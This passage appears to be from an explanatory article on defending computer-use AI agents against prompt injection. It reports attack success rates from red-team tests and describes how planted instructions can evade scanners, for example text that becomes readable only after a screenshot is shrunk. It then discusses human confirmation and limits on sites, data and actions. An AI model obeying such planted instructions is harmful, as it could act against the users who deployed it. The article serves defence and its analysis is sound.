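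The security company Gray Swan built a test called ART with the UK AI Security Institute. It covers injections into AI agents in general, so the results do not measure how well a model handles screenshots. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in this test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates of up to 92%.

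If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give about 38% after ten, close to the actual figure. It would give 99% after 100, which is higher than the actual figure, so Opus 4.5 must have resisted some of the attacks consistently. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that Mythos Preview's rate rose only from 0.6% with one attempt to 4.8% with 100. The Decoder reports that in a later Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

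Much of this evidence reaches the public through Anthropic's own system cards. Outsiders designed the attacks, but Anthropic decided which comparisons to publish.

### Scanning the same picture that the model receives

A scan is reliable only if it examines the picture that the model receives. Screens are often larger than a model's image limit, so some program has to shrink the screenshot first. Anthropic gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 screen. In a screenshot shrunk to 1280×720 it is about 5 pixels wide:

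16 × 1280 ÷ 3840 ≈ 5.3

Small print shrinks by the same factor, so a scanner that examined the original might flag a sentence too small for Claude to read in the copy. This would only cause a false alarm.

Text that becomes readable only when a screenshot is shrunk is more dangerous than text that shrinking makes unreadable. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, which can produce shapes that nobody noticed at full size. A scanner or a person could then approve a harmless-looking original while the model receives a copy with readable instructions. Cropping can also change the meaning, for example by cutting "Do not" from the start of a line.

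With the older version of the computer use tool, Anthropic's API silently shrank oversized screenshots. The current version, identified by an August 2026 date, rejects them with an error, so the application has to resize them before sending. Anthropic's guidance mainly concerns clicks, which miss their targets when the model and the application use pictures of different sizes. The change also helps with security, because the API no longer has to alter the picture before passing it to the model.

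The developer's software now resizes the screenshots, so any check the developer adds has to run after the resizing. The logs should contain the resized copies too.

When Claude cannot read small text, it can zoom in by requesting part of the screen at full resolution. The enlarged picture also needs scanning, because it can reveal a sentence that was unreadable in the first screenshot. Anthropic's classifiers scan everything the tool returns, including the enlarged picture, but a developer who checks only full screenshots would miss that picture.

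The screen can also change after the scan. Claude can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. It plans them all from a screenshot taken before the first action, so if the click opens an unexpected dialog, the typing may go into it. Anthropic tells developers to stop the sequence when an action fails, but a click that lands on the wrong window may not count as a failure. Developers can restrict Claude to one action at a time, which makes the task slower.

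### When no person is watching

Anthropic calls human confirmation before irreversible actions, such as purchases and messages, the most effective defence against prompt injection, but it cannot work in a job that runs overnight with nobody present. Suppose a company has Claude enter 500 invoices into its accounts overnight. On the fortieth invoice, the scanner flags a sentence as a possible planted instruction. Claude asks whether the instruction is genuine, but nobody is there to answer.

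A simple application could even record the job as finished when Claude has only asked the user a question. Anthropic's sample loop, for example, treats any text reply with no further action as the end of the task. The developer may then be tempted to turn the scan off, which would remove the protection from jobs where nobody could notice an attack.

A better option is to keep the scan and change what happens after a flag. The application could give each invoice its own session, set aside any invoice that leads to a question, and continue with the next. If the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of them, an employee would find about 10 set aside in the morning. This does not suit an urgent task or a single long task that cannot continue without an answer.

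Asking users to confirm actions has limits even when someone is present, because people who have to approve every click soon stop reading the requests. In Chrome's side panel, Claude now approves its own actions by default when the check classifies them as safe, and it pauses for some high-risk ones, such as downloading a file. Users can switch back to approving every action. Attack success rates at or near zero in tests give Anthropic some justification for this default, but a new kind of attack may not face any human check.

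The alternative is to limit what a successful attack could do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares building a model that is always harmless to building software that is always harmless, and argues from decades of experience in computer security that this is not enough. Like Lockdown Mode, which blocks the route out instead of detecting the attack, a limit on an agent works whether or not anything recognises the planted text. Anthropic's documentation suggests limits of three kinds:

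- Sites. Administrators can restrict Claude in Chrome to an approved list. Anthropic itself blocks some categories, such as adult and pirated content, and has Claude ask before opening a financial site.
- Data. Whatever is visible in the tabs Claude works in becomes part of the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts.
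- Actions. Anthropic's browser tool has file uploads and the running of JavaScript code switched off until the developer enables them. For tasks that need a login, Anthropic recommends a special account with few permissions.

Approved sites can still be unsafe, because strangers can write on many of them. A company's own email system, for example, displays messages from outside senders. Limiting the agent to a few sites also makes it less useful for tasks such as comparing prices across the web.

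The limits have to be in the software or the account settings, not in the prompt. For the invoices, the company could give Claude an account that can read the inbox and create draft payments but cannot release them. A planted instruction might still change the bank details on a draft, so the employee who releases the payments in the morning should check those details against the supplier's existing record, not the invoice Claude read.
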